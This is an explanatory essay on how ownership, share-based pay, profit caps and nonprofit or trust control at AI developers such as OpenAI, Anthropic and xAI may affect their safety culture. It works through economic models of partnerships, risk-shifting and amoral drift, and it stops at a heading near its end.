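# How ownership and compensation structures shape safety culture at AI developers

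## Ownership, pay and safety culture at AI developers

AI developers are the companies that train the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each say their mission is to benefit humanity, and some developers have built that mission into their ownership structure. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, later took investors whose returns were capped at a fixed multiple of their investment, and now runs its business through a company that a charity controls. Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of its directors. Both companies also pay staff partly in shares, so the engineers who might slow down a release have a financial interest in it.

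People disagree about whether ownership and pay structures change how a company handles danger. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company's arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet and concludes that, whatever their legal form, they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Evaluating these views requires some terms from company law and compensation.

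### What an owner owns

Shareholders in an ordinary company have a residual claim, meaning a right to whatever income remains after the company has paid its staff, lenders, suppliers and taxes. They also vote on large questions such as a merger, and they elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. In the simplest case, someone with 5% of the shares gets 5% of the remaining income and 5% of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) treats this "one share, one vote" rule as fundamental because it keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

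Many companies depart from the rule, usually by selling the public shares with few votes while the founders keep shares with many. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American stock-market debuts in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic goes further than most by dividing income, general votes and control of the board among different holders. Its seven co-founders cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share that carries no income. Amazon and Google hold shares with income and almost no votes, and the trust, which also receives no income, elects a majority of the board.

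Ownership forms differ in who holds these rights. In a professional partnership, senior people who work in the firm own it, share its profits and usually cannot sell their stakes freely. Law firm partners, for example, divide the year's profit and give up their stakes when they retire. Under outside ownership, investors who do not work in the firm hold the rights, as a pension fund does when it owns shares in Alphabet. Siegler (2026) points out in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that large technology companies have become outside owners of AI developers on a huge scale, though without controlling stakes.

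A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes it as on course to become the most valuable one. Nonprofit control is a charity's legal power to appoint and remove a business's directors, whatever share of the profits the charity owns. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares in OpenAI's business but can replace any of its directors at any time.

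### Pay in shares

Suppose an engineer joins a private AI developer with a grant of 4,800 shares over four years. The shares vest, or become fully hers, at a rate of 100 a month. The grant has a one-year cliff, so none vest until she has worked there for a year. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets no shares. At twelve months, 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that.

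She still cannot easily turn her vested shares into cash, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. After two years, for example, the company might let her sell 500 of her 2,400 vested shares at a set price. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up bars her from selling for a period after the listing. With a six-month lock-up and a November listing, she could not sell until May.

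These terms determine when employees get their money. An engineer who objects to a release a month before her vesting cliff risks more by quarrelling with management than a colleague who sold shares last year. That may make her less willing to object, but this is a guess about motive, and the opposite is possible. Having money in the bank could make the colleague more willing to speak up, or it could make him stop caring.

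### Who owns and who controls the developers in December 2026

Of the five developers below, two are independent companies and three are parts of larger ones. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its own shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported xAI's change of name in July, and Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October that Musk planned to change it again, to SpaceXSI.

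| Developer | Legal position | Who has the income rights | Who controls votes and directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private PBC | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The Foundation appoints and can remove every director |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed November 2026 | Public investors, co-founders, staff, Amazon, Google and others | The trust appoints four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
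| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta's AI unit | Part of Meta, an ordinary listed company | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of Meta's votes |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, listed June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, through shares that elect most of SpaceX's board |

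OpenAI's percentages date from October 2025, and the company has sold a lot of stock since. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November, and it plans to list in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). New shares dilute every holder who does not buy more, so the percentages probably overstate some stakes. Musk's position is the simplest of the five. According to SpaceX's prospectus (*S-1/A*), he elects a majority of the board through one class of shares, and he also elects the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

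As the last column shows, no outside investor controls any of the five companies, so outside shareholders are poorly placed to vote out cautious managers. But even investors without a vote can influence these companies by declining to buy new shares, because the companies need more money. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Deutscher relays a report that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

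### Safety culture and its visible signs

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety requires time or money. Precautions that require neither reveal very little about its culture. Because safety culture is hard to measure directly, it helps to split it into three outcomes that leave evidence.

Mission retention is whether an organisation keeps acting on its stated purpose, and keeps its commitments, as its owners and size change. One sign of it is a kept commitment, ideally one that hurt the company commercially. For example, a company that promised outside testing before each release might still do it when a rival has just launched. Risk-taking is how much danger the company accepts in exchange for speed or revenue. A delayed release is evidence of restraint if the delay was for safety and the product was otherwise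 ready. Norm enforcement is colleagues noticing, reporting and penalising breaches of shared standards. One sign of it is a reported breach, such as an engineer telling the safety team that a manager skipped a required test. A rise in reports can mean either more breaches or more willingness to report them, so the counts need careful interpretation.

Faithfulness to a mission, strict enforcement of rules and low risk don't always go together. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", so building powerful systems is part of its purpose, and the company could accept a good deal of risk while staying faithful to its mission. A firm could also police small breaches strictly, and its leaders could still take one enormous gamble.

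### How structure could reach culture

Ownership affects safety culture partly by determining who gains from speed. Shareholders profit when a product ships early and the share price rises. OpenAI once limited this by sending profit above 100 times an original investment to its nonprofit, but, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, all its shareholders now have ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, also gains. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), and it will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a virtue because growth funds charity, but it also means that the body with the power to slow the company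 down grows richer when the company speeds up. Anthropic's trust has no such financial interest, though it also has no comparable fortune to give away.

A second channel is who bears the loss from an accident. Take a company worth $50 billion that is considering a release with a 90% chance of adding $10 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Leaving aside benefits to customers, the expected result for everyone together, in billions, is

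0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

Shareholders can lose no more than the company itself, so their own sum is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4.

They gain a net $4 billion on average from a release that leaves the world $11 billion worse off. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means taking a gamble whose gains go to the decision-maker while others bear much of the loss. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no shareholder's stake could cover damage like that. But such a catastrophe would also harm shareholders and engineers personally, which gives them a reason for caution that a banker making bad loans does not have.

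According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a dangerous model. A board may also be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal right to make. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. The episode is good evidence of this limit on a board's power, though it reveals little about safety decisions as such, because an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety.

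Finally, ownership and pay affect who joins a company and who stays. Large share grants may attract people who care about money, while a credible mission may attract people who care about the mission, and vesting gives both groups a reason to stay for a while. A change of owner can quickly alter this mix of people. In a complaint reported by Bloomberg Government, a shareholder group said co-founders left xAI in an "exodus" after SpaceX bought it. This is consistent with ownership affecting who stays, but it is impossible to tell from the departures alone whether the people who left were the more cautious ones or whether they left because of the new owner.

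### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Founders choose structures, and they choose them for reasons. This is the selection problem, and it is the main difficulty with nearly all the evidence on ownership and safety. Imagine that cautious founders delay four risky releases in ten whatever the structure, that other founders delay one in ten, and that a safety trust adds one further delay in ten. If only cautious founders set up trusts, companies with a trust will delay five in ten and companies without one will delay one in ten. The comparison then breaks down as follows:

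observed gap (4) = effect of the trust (1) + gap that would have existed anyway (3).

A simple comparison of the two groups would put the trust's effect at four times its actual size. But the trust can also influence who joins the company. Employees' caution is a real effect of the structure if the trust attracted cautious engineers, but not if cautious people set up the trust in the first place. The two cases look much the same from outside.

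Timing also makes it hard to isolate the effects of a restructuring. OpenAI says its 2025 restructuring gave it a structure for raising capital and for attracting and retaining talent. If its conduct changed afterwards, the new structure might be responsible, or the desire for capital might have caused both the restructuring and the change in conduct.

Researchers have several partial ways of dealing with selection. In economic theory, a modeller assumes the people stay the same, changes their contract and works out what they would then do. This can show the direction of an incentive's effect but not its size in a real company, and it will miss devotion to a mission unless the modeller includes it.

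Natural experiments rely on a law or an accident of timing that changes the rules for some firms but not for similar ones. Researchers subtract the change in outcomes at the unaffected firms from the change at the affected firms. If loan losses rise by three percentage points at the affected banks and by two at the others, the estimated effect is one point, provided that losses in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Studies of firms that converted by choice, such as partnerships that sold shares to the public, often use the same method, but their estimates are less reliable because those firms chose when to convert. A bank that lists to trade on a larger scale was going to take more risk anyway. Matching it with banks of similar size and age removes only the differences that researchers have measured.

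Experiments that assign pay at random prevent participants from selecting into a pay scheme at the start. But they usually involve small stakes over a short time, with participants who do not have millions of dollars in unvested shares.

There are only a handful of AI developers, they have only a few years of history, and their ownership and pay structures were not randomly assigned, so statistical analysis can't show much about how those structures affect safety. A case history can at least trace one decision and establish who had the power to stop it, whether they tried, and what reasons they gave at the time. Even this depends on what companies disclose, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it need not publish much. A trust with no veto on record may be weak, may have had nothing to veto, or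 may have settled the matter in an unrecorded private conversation.

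## What economic theory predicts about partners, shareholders and nonprofits

Most large companies belong to investors who do not work in them. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) explain that this separation can lead managers to take the firm's money for themselves, slack off, or expand the business for its own sake. Economists have also asked why some firms have no outside owners. They were writing about lawyers, bankers and nursing homes, but the mechanisms they describe might also make people at an AI developer more or less careful.

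### Peer pressure among partners

A partner who works harder bears the whole cost of the effort and receives only a fraction of what it earns. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, start from this problem. In a simple version of their model, N partners split the profit equally, each unit of effort e adds v to the firm's profit, and effort costs the partner ce²/2, so each extra hour is more tiring than the last. A partner who thinks only of her own gain chooses

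e = v/(Nc),

although all the partners would be better off if everyone chose v/c. With 10 partners she does a tenth of the ideal amount. With 1,000 she does a thousandth.

Large partnerships exist and their members evidently do work, so they must have some other motive. Kandel and Lazear's answer is peer pressure, in which they include shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring. If each missing unit of effort costs a partner p in shame or guilt, her choice becomes

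e = (v/N + p)/c.

Ideal effort then requires p = 0.9v with 10 partners and p = 0.999v with 1,000. Even in the small firm, the profit share provides only a tenth of the necessary motive, and pressure from colleagues has to provide the rest. Finding someone to apply that pressure gets much harder as the firm grows. Suppose a partner sees a colleague skip a check worth $20,000 to the firm. Her share of the loss is $2,000 among 10 partners and $20 among 1,000. She may be willing to have an awkward conversation over $2,000, but probably not over $20. Huddart and Liang (2005), in *Profit Sharing and Monitoring in Partnerships*, therefore consider reducing shirking either by keeping the partnership small or by spending resources on monitoring.

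Adams, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, objects that effort can rise with the number of partners if one person's effort makes another's more productive. Adams suggests that this is why the free-rider problem is substantial in medical and legal practices, where people work largely independently, and less important in manufacturing. Training a large model is probably closer to manufacturing in this respect, since one team's faulty data can spoil everyone's work.

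A bigger difficulty for safety is that profit sharing gives colleagues a reason to push each other towards whatever raises profit. They will insist on a check if skipping it would lose the firm money. But if the check delays a launch and any harm would fall on outsiders, they have a reason to pressure whoever insists on it. The model therefore predicts that members of a small partnership will enforce norms strongly, but those norms need not be about safety.

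### Whom partners let in

Partnerships should also be pickier than corporations about whom they take on. If a candidate would bring in $200,000 a year and could earn $100,000 elsewhere, a corporation would hire her for $100,000 and keep the other $100,000. But if ten partners who each bring in $300,000 admitted her as an equal, each partner's share would drop from $300,000 to about $291,000, so they would turn her away. The economist Benjamin Ward noticed this reluctance in 1958, and *A Theory of Partnerships* (Levin and Tadelis, 2002) uses it to explain why partnerships exist.

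In one economic model, people differ in ability, and the quality of a firm's service is the average ability of its staff. Clients can judge that quality only some of the time, and otherwise pay for the quality they expect. This tempts every firm to hire weaker people. Partners have more reason to resist, because they must share profits with each recruit.

The table shows a case where ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm has a fixed cost of 12. Cost and profit are averages over everyone the firm could hire. The efficient policy is to hire everyone with ability above 40.

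| How often clients can judge quality | Lowest ability in the corporation | Lowest ability in the partnership | Corporation's profit | Partnership's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 | 51 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Two times in three | 28 | 40 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Half the time | 20 | 31 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

When clients can always judge quality, the partnership is too selective in hiring and earns less than a shareholder-owned firm. As clients get worse at judging quality, this selectivity offsets the temptation to lower standards. In this example, the partnership earns more when clients can judge quality between about 27% and 82% of the time, and neither kind of firm makes a profit below 27%. Levin and Tadelis think this explains why partnerships have been common in law, medicine and consulting but rare in manufacturing.

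An AI developer's customers can test how well a model writes code, but they can't easily test how it will behave in a rare and dangerous situation. On safety, they are like a law firm's clients, who can't easily judge the quality of what they buy. But quality in this theory means talent, and a talented team can be reckless. Partners would screen recruits for caution only if a careless colleague was likely to cost them money.

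Equal sharing also breaks down when the best partners have much better offers elsewhere. If the most productive partner can earn more than an equal share at another firm, she leaves, each remaining partner's share falls, and the next most productive partner has a reason to follow. A corporation can pay its most productive people more to keep them. AI researchers have plenty of outside offers, so an equal partnership would be hard to hold together. It would also be hard to finance. Levin and Tadelis suggest that prospective partners' limited wealth may be a handicap, and no group of engineers could have put up the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026.

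### Stakes that partners cannot freely sell

Contracts cannot easily specify good mentoring, so a firm can't just pay busy partners to train juniors. In *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital*, Morrison and Wilhelm argue that partners have a reason to train them anyway, because they need skilled successors to buy their stakes. A partner cannot sell her stake to just anyone, and the successor who buys it has to stay until clients have found out how good the new partners are. An unskilled junior would refuse to buy, because the firm's reputation would suffer while he still held the stake.

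Suppose a partner can sell her stake for $5 million if she has trained her successor well and $1 million otherwise, and the training takes time worth $500,000 to her. Training leaves her $3.5 million better off. If she could instead sell on a stock exchange today, at a price of $5 million that reflects the firm's past reputation, she could collect the same amount without doing the training. Investors who noticed that training had stopped would pay less, so being able to sell freely weakens her motive to train only to the extent that the market is slow to notice. Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, later argued that banks went public when technology made the human skills passed on through such training less important.

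The same reasoning applies to any careful habit whose absence takes years to show, including much of the safety work at an AI developer. An engineer who has sold all her shares in a tender offer has none left to lose value if a model she worked on causes harm three years later. Unvested shares give her a financial interest for longer, but she can sell those too once they vest and any lock-up ends. A partner who must wait for a successor before she can sell her stake remains financially exposed to the consequences of her work for much longer.

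### People who were never clients

Partners guard their reputation because clients come back. *Investment-Banking Relationships*, a study of American banking from 1933 to 2007, describes small partnerships that advised companies expecting to win those companies' later share and bond issues. A banker who cheated such a client could lose decades of business.

Partners who protect their clients will not necessarily protect everyone else, because the people harmed by an AI accident may never have been clients. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can't respond by cancelling a subscription. They can sue or vote for politicians who promise regulation, and paying customers may leave in disgust. These penalties are slower and less certain than the loss of a harmed client, so they give partners less reason to prevent the accident.

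Loyalty to clients can even harm others. An auditor who depends on one large client has a reason to overlook problems in that client's accounts, which hurts investors who rely on them. An AI developer could likewise please its business customers by removing safeguards they find annoying. The partnership models fit better when the harm falls on customers, as when an AI agent deletes a company's files.

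### Limited liability

Partners in a traditional partnership had another reason for caution, because creditors could pursue their personal wealth if the firm failed. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that limited liability shifts the risk to someone else rather than eliminating it. They imagine an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 in a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. No lender would agree, since the entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to put the money into a venture with a large but unlikely payoff.

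A smaller case shows the arithmetic of this risk-shifting. A firm has promised to repay lenders $80 million. It can choose a project that pays $100 million for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of paying $180 million and nothing. The gamble is worth $90 million on average, $10 million less than the safe project, but the owner's own expected return, in millions, is higher:

safe project: 100 − 80 = 20

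gamble: 0.5 × (180 − 80) + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

The lenders' expected repayment falls from $80 million to $40 million. If they expect this, they will lend only $40 million for a promised repayment of $80 million. The owner then has $40 million in cash and a stake worth $50 million, a total of $90 million. If the owner could have made a believable promise to choose the safe project, the total would have been $100 million. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the owner bears this loss, and so has an interest in accepting loan terms that restrain the temptation to choose the riskier project.

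Bystanders who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack have no contract with the developer that charges it for the risk or sets conditions. The owners will take bystanders' losses into account only if they care about these people or the law forces them to, for example through compulsory insurance.

Giving managers shares is a standard remedy for self-serving management, but it may also encourage dangerous gambles. Ma and Shleifer note that Jensen and Meckling emphasised private mechanisms such as financial incentives. A grant of shares brings a manager's interests closer to the shareholders', so if the shareholders gain from a dangerous gamble, the manager does too.

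### Giving up profit on purpose

A founder can also weaken the profit motive deliberately. Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits are a response to "contractual failure". A buyer who can't check what she is paying for may prefer a seller who can't pocket the savings from cheating her. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models this idea. The founder takes payment before choosing the quality, which no court can verify. Cutting corners saves money but weighs on her conscience or harms her reputation. In a for-profit firm she keeps the savings as cash. In a nonprofit she can spend them only inside the firm, on better offices or longer holidays, and she values each dollar spent this way at less than a dollar in cash.

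Suppose a nursing home could save $100,000 by sedating residents instead of employing enough staff, but its founder's guilt would feel to her like a loss of $70,000. If the home is for-profit, she comes out $30,000 ahead by using the sedatives. If it is a nonprofit and d is 0.5, the saving is worth only $50,000 to her, less than the $70,000 loss, so she employs enough staff. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research in which for-profit nursing homes did use more sedatives than nonprofit ones.

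This mechanism applies to AI better than the partnership models do, because it does not require the victim to be a customer. Weaker incentives reduce the reward for any saving that causes harm, which discourages such savings if the person in charge minds the harm at all. But the model does not explain why founders would choose nonprofit status for the sake of strangers. Its founders give up profit because buyers pay more to a seller they trust, and strangers pay nothing. Within the model, a founder who cared about strangers could keep the profits and behave well. She would need a reason from outside the model to choose nonprofit status, such as worry about who will run the company after her.

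Glaeser and Shleifer also observe that the commitment is worth something only if the founder cannot later convert the firm to a for-profit and pocket the profits. The founder gives up more as profits grow. If d is 0.5, nonprofit status costs the founder $50,000 on a profit of $100,000 and $5 billion on a profit of $10 billion. Warren suggests in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that the alternative uses of the money may lose their value quickly, so the real cost at that scale is probably higher. Glaeser and Shleifer infer that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

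OpenAI's move from a charity to capped profits and then to ordinary shares appears to fit the model, but the company said it changed because it needed capital, which is not a factor in the model. Its current structure also weakens profit incentives less than a true nonprofit would, because staff and investors can still profit personally.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term amoral drift for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

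Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders care about harm to the extent that they feel responsible for it. Suppose a company has a million shares, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers an extra $10 per share. A sole owner would mind the pollution as much as losing $20 million, so she would refuse the extra $10 million. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. If her decision has a one in 100,000 chance of settling the outcome, she minds her part in the pollution only as much as losing $200, so she sells. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bidder to win. Directors who foresee such a bid start polluting first to keep control. Many also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

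A founder can guard against this with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. The big AI developers already have such defences, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to drift, because both gave equity to "superstakeholders", the employees and technology companies they depend on. An employee paid only a salary prefers a stable employer, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Equity gives her a share of the gains. Unlike ordinary shareholders, employees can also cripple the company by leaving, and a cloud supplier can do so by withdrawing computing power.

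The chapter's main case is the reinstatement of Sam Altman at OpenAI in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave for Microsoft while investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024 employees could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. They clearly had money at stake, but the chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation. Many of them may have trusted Altman, or thought the board was wrecking the mission.

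Kandel and Lazear's arithmetic suggests that equity should affect how staff behave in a confrontation over the whole company's future more than how carefully they do their daily work. An engineer who owns 0.001% of a company and adds $10 million to its value by skipping a test gains $100, which gives her little reason to skip it. But if the company is valued at $80 billion, her stake is worth $800,000, and a fight over the chief executive might wipe it out. She gives up very little by signing a protest letter to protect it.

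One remedy discussed in the chapter is to grant staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over people's pay, and shares that vest after three years cannot reflect a harm that appears after ten. Another is cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the holdings of the people who pushed for the change. This requires lenders who will accept low returns for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter there are probably too few of them.

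### The case for outside owners

It is also possible to derive the opposite prediction, that outside owners will be more careful than insiders. Return to the earlier example of a $50 billion company whose release has a 90% chance of adding $10 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. An insider who owns 1% of the company and nothing else expects to gain $40 million. A pension fund owns 1% of the company and 1% of every other business, and suppose the remaining damage falls on those businesses. Its expected result, in millions, is

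0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110.

The fund should oppose the release. It also has little to gain from a race in which one developer it owns takes customers from another.

However, diversification can also make owners more tolerant of risk at any one company. An investor with hundreds of holdings can absorb one company's failure far more easily than a partner with all her wealth in the firm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that venture capitalists have an incentive to encourage high-risk strategies because they count on one or two big successes. Theory therefore predicts that diversified owners will worry less than insiders about bankruptcy and more about a disaster that hurts the whole economy. Even then, injuries and deaths would affect a fund's returns only indirectly, and outside funds have too few votes at the leading developers to insist on caution.

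Insiders may also be wrong about the odds. People who join an AI developer presumably tend to believe that it can build the technology safely, and colleagues who share the belief are unlikely to correct it. Suppose they put the chance of disaster at 2% when it is really 10%. Even someone who counts every dollar of harm to strangers will then calculate, in billions,

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = +5.8,

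and will approve in good conscience a release that on average leaves the world $11 billion worse off. Anyone who puts the risk below about 4.8% will make the same choice. Making insiders care more about the public would not prevent this mistake. Someone with a different estimate of the danger would need the power to stop the release, and that could be a regulator, an insurer or an independent director as easily as a shareholder.

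## How a profit cap changes the appetite for risk

From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI capped what its investors and employees could earn and reserved anything above the caps for its nonprofit. Such a cap can discourage risk-shifting, which depends on the risk-taker keeping the gains, but only under narrow conditions.

### The capped payoff

If an investment would return V without a cap, and the cap is C, the investor receives

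min(V, C),

the smaller of the two. Measure both as multiples of the investor's stake, and suppose a company has two plans. The cautious plan returns 50 times the stake with probability 0.9, the reckless plan returns 500 times the stake with probability 0.2, and each otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the investor's expected returns are

cautious: 0.9 × 50 = 45

reckless: 0.2 × 500 = 100,

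so she wants the reckless plan. With a cap of 100 they become

cautious: 0.9 × min(50, 100) = 45

reckless: 0.2 × min(500, 100) = 20,

and she wants the cautious one. She has not become a better person. The cap has simply removed most of the prize.

If the returns are ten times smaller, the cautious plan pays 5 and the reckless plan pays 50, with expected returns of 4.5 and 10. Neither plan reaches the cap, so the investor prefers the reckless plan, as she would without a cap. With these probabilities, a cap changes her choice only if it is below 4.5 times what the cautious plan pays, or 225 in the first case and 22.5 in the second. A cap of 100 therefore has no effect on most of the gambles a young company takes, but it starts to matter when the company might become enormous.

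A profit cap does not make investors count harm to outsiders. If two plans both return 50 times the stake with probability 0.9, and one of them also has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, a purely selfish investor values both at 45 with or without the cap. But the cap can make precautions free for investors who have already reached it. Suppose a safety measure would reduce a guaranteed return from 150 times the stake to 120. Under a cap of 100, the investor gets 100 either way, so she has no financial reason to object, and the nonprofit bears the whole cost.

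Under a fixed cap, investors still have a reason to want the company to move quickly, because a payment is worth more to them the sooner it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of 100 is worth about 62 today if it arrives in five years and about 39 if it arrives in ten.

The nonprofit, by contrast, receives whatever exceeds the cap, which in the first example is nothing under the cautious plan and an average of 0.2 × 400 = 80 under the reckless one. If it cared only about money, it would prefer the reckless plan, which the cap made unattractive to investors. At OpenAI the nonprofit was in charge, and its directors had a legal duty to the mission rather than to its finances. The structure relied on that duty to restrain the nonprofit, because the cap restrained only the investors and staff.

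Finally, investors have to believe that the cap will last. If they think the company will lift it with probability q before paying them, the reckless plan is worth

0.2 × [100(1 − q) + 500q] = 20 + 80q,

which is more than 45 once q passes about 0.31. A one-in-three chance of renegotiation is enough to undo the restraint completely.

### The terms OpenAI offered

OpenAI (2019) announced the arrangement in March 2019, when it had about 100 employees and expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. The company would negotiate later caps in advance with each investor or employee, and it expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on payouts.

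The announcement presented the cap mainly as a way to share wealth. OpenAI expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors, and wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Altman later described the structure as an attempt to get "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". Restraining investors' appetite for risk was at most a side effect, which may explain why the first cap was so high. TechCrunch reported early worries about the high cap, noting that a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap applied.

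Lower caps for later investors also limited their incentive to take risks, since a cap has to fall as the price of entry rises to have the same effect. An investor who buys in at ten times the price gets a tenth of the multiple from the same plan, so the returns of 50 and 500 in the first example become 5 and 50. With a cap of 100, this investor would still prefer the reckless plan. A cap of 7 would reduce that plan's expected return to 1.4, below the cautious plan's 4.5.

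OpenAI's profit caps apparently fell. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public statements, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Accounts of Microsoft's terms conflict. The Fletcher School puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports a much lower figure. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the cumulative investment of $13 billion.

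A footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. This matches 2023 press reports about how the cap would rise, so the $92 billion was probably Microsoft's ceiling rather than a forecast. At that rate, the ceiling would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten. This would give an investor who had already reached the ceiling a reason to wait, but it would also steadily restore the large potential returns that the cap had removed.

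Staff had capped returns too. Sherwood News explains that OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the usual restricted stock or options. A PPU is a claim on a share of the company's future profits. Its holder makes money if the company distributes profits or if someone buys the unit, for example in a tender offer.

It is unclear how the caps on these units worked, but a hypothetical cap of ten times the starting value shows how they could affect colleagues differently. An engineer who received her units when OpenAI was worth $29 billion would reach the cap at $290 billion, ignoring dilution. A colleague who joined when it was worth $80 billion would reach it at $800 billion. At OpenAI's October 2025 value of $500 billion, the first engineer could gain nothing from further growth, so she would want to avoid a disaster until she could sell her units, and then sell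 them. Her colleague could still gain from a risky release. A cap set person by person can therefore divide a team over the same release and give its longest-serving members the least financial reason to stay.

### Why OpenAI removed it

Altman was still citing the cap as a safeguard in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that binding legal commitments limited the profits of investors and employees. By late 2024 new investors were bargaining to remove it. According to the Fletcher School, a $6.6 billion funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business without profit caps.

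OpenAI first proposed to end both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit's control but still planned to remove the caps. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* predicted that investors would accept continued nonprofit control in exchange for uncapped returns. The Information reported that OpenAI believed the revised plan would satisfy its commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and noted that removing the caps also made a stock-market listing possible again. The recapitalisation of October 2025 replaced everyone's profit interests with ordinary stock.

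The main reason OpenAI gave for dropping the cap was that it needed to raise money. In his letter to staff announcing the May plan, Altman wrote that serving the world's demand for AI required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had also told a court that its competitors could offer conventional equity, while its own profit interests were less familiar to investors and recruits. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will want a discount for accepting a cap, and a company that needs this much capital can't offer many discounts.

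Altman also argued in his letter that the cap made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many strong companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Presumably, he thought competition would keep any one company's profits from becoming so large that the public needs a special claim on them. But if returns were unlikely to reach the cap, investors would have had little reason to make their money conditional on its removal. Their insistence suggests that they thought very large returns were a real possibility, although some may just have disliked the complexity.

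### What the nonprofit gave up

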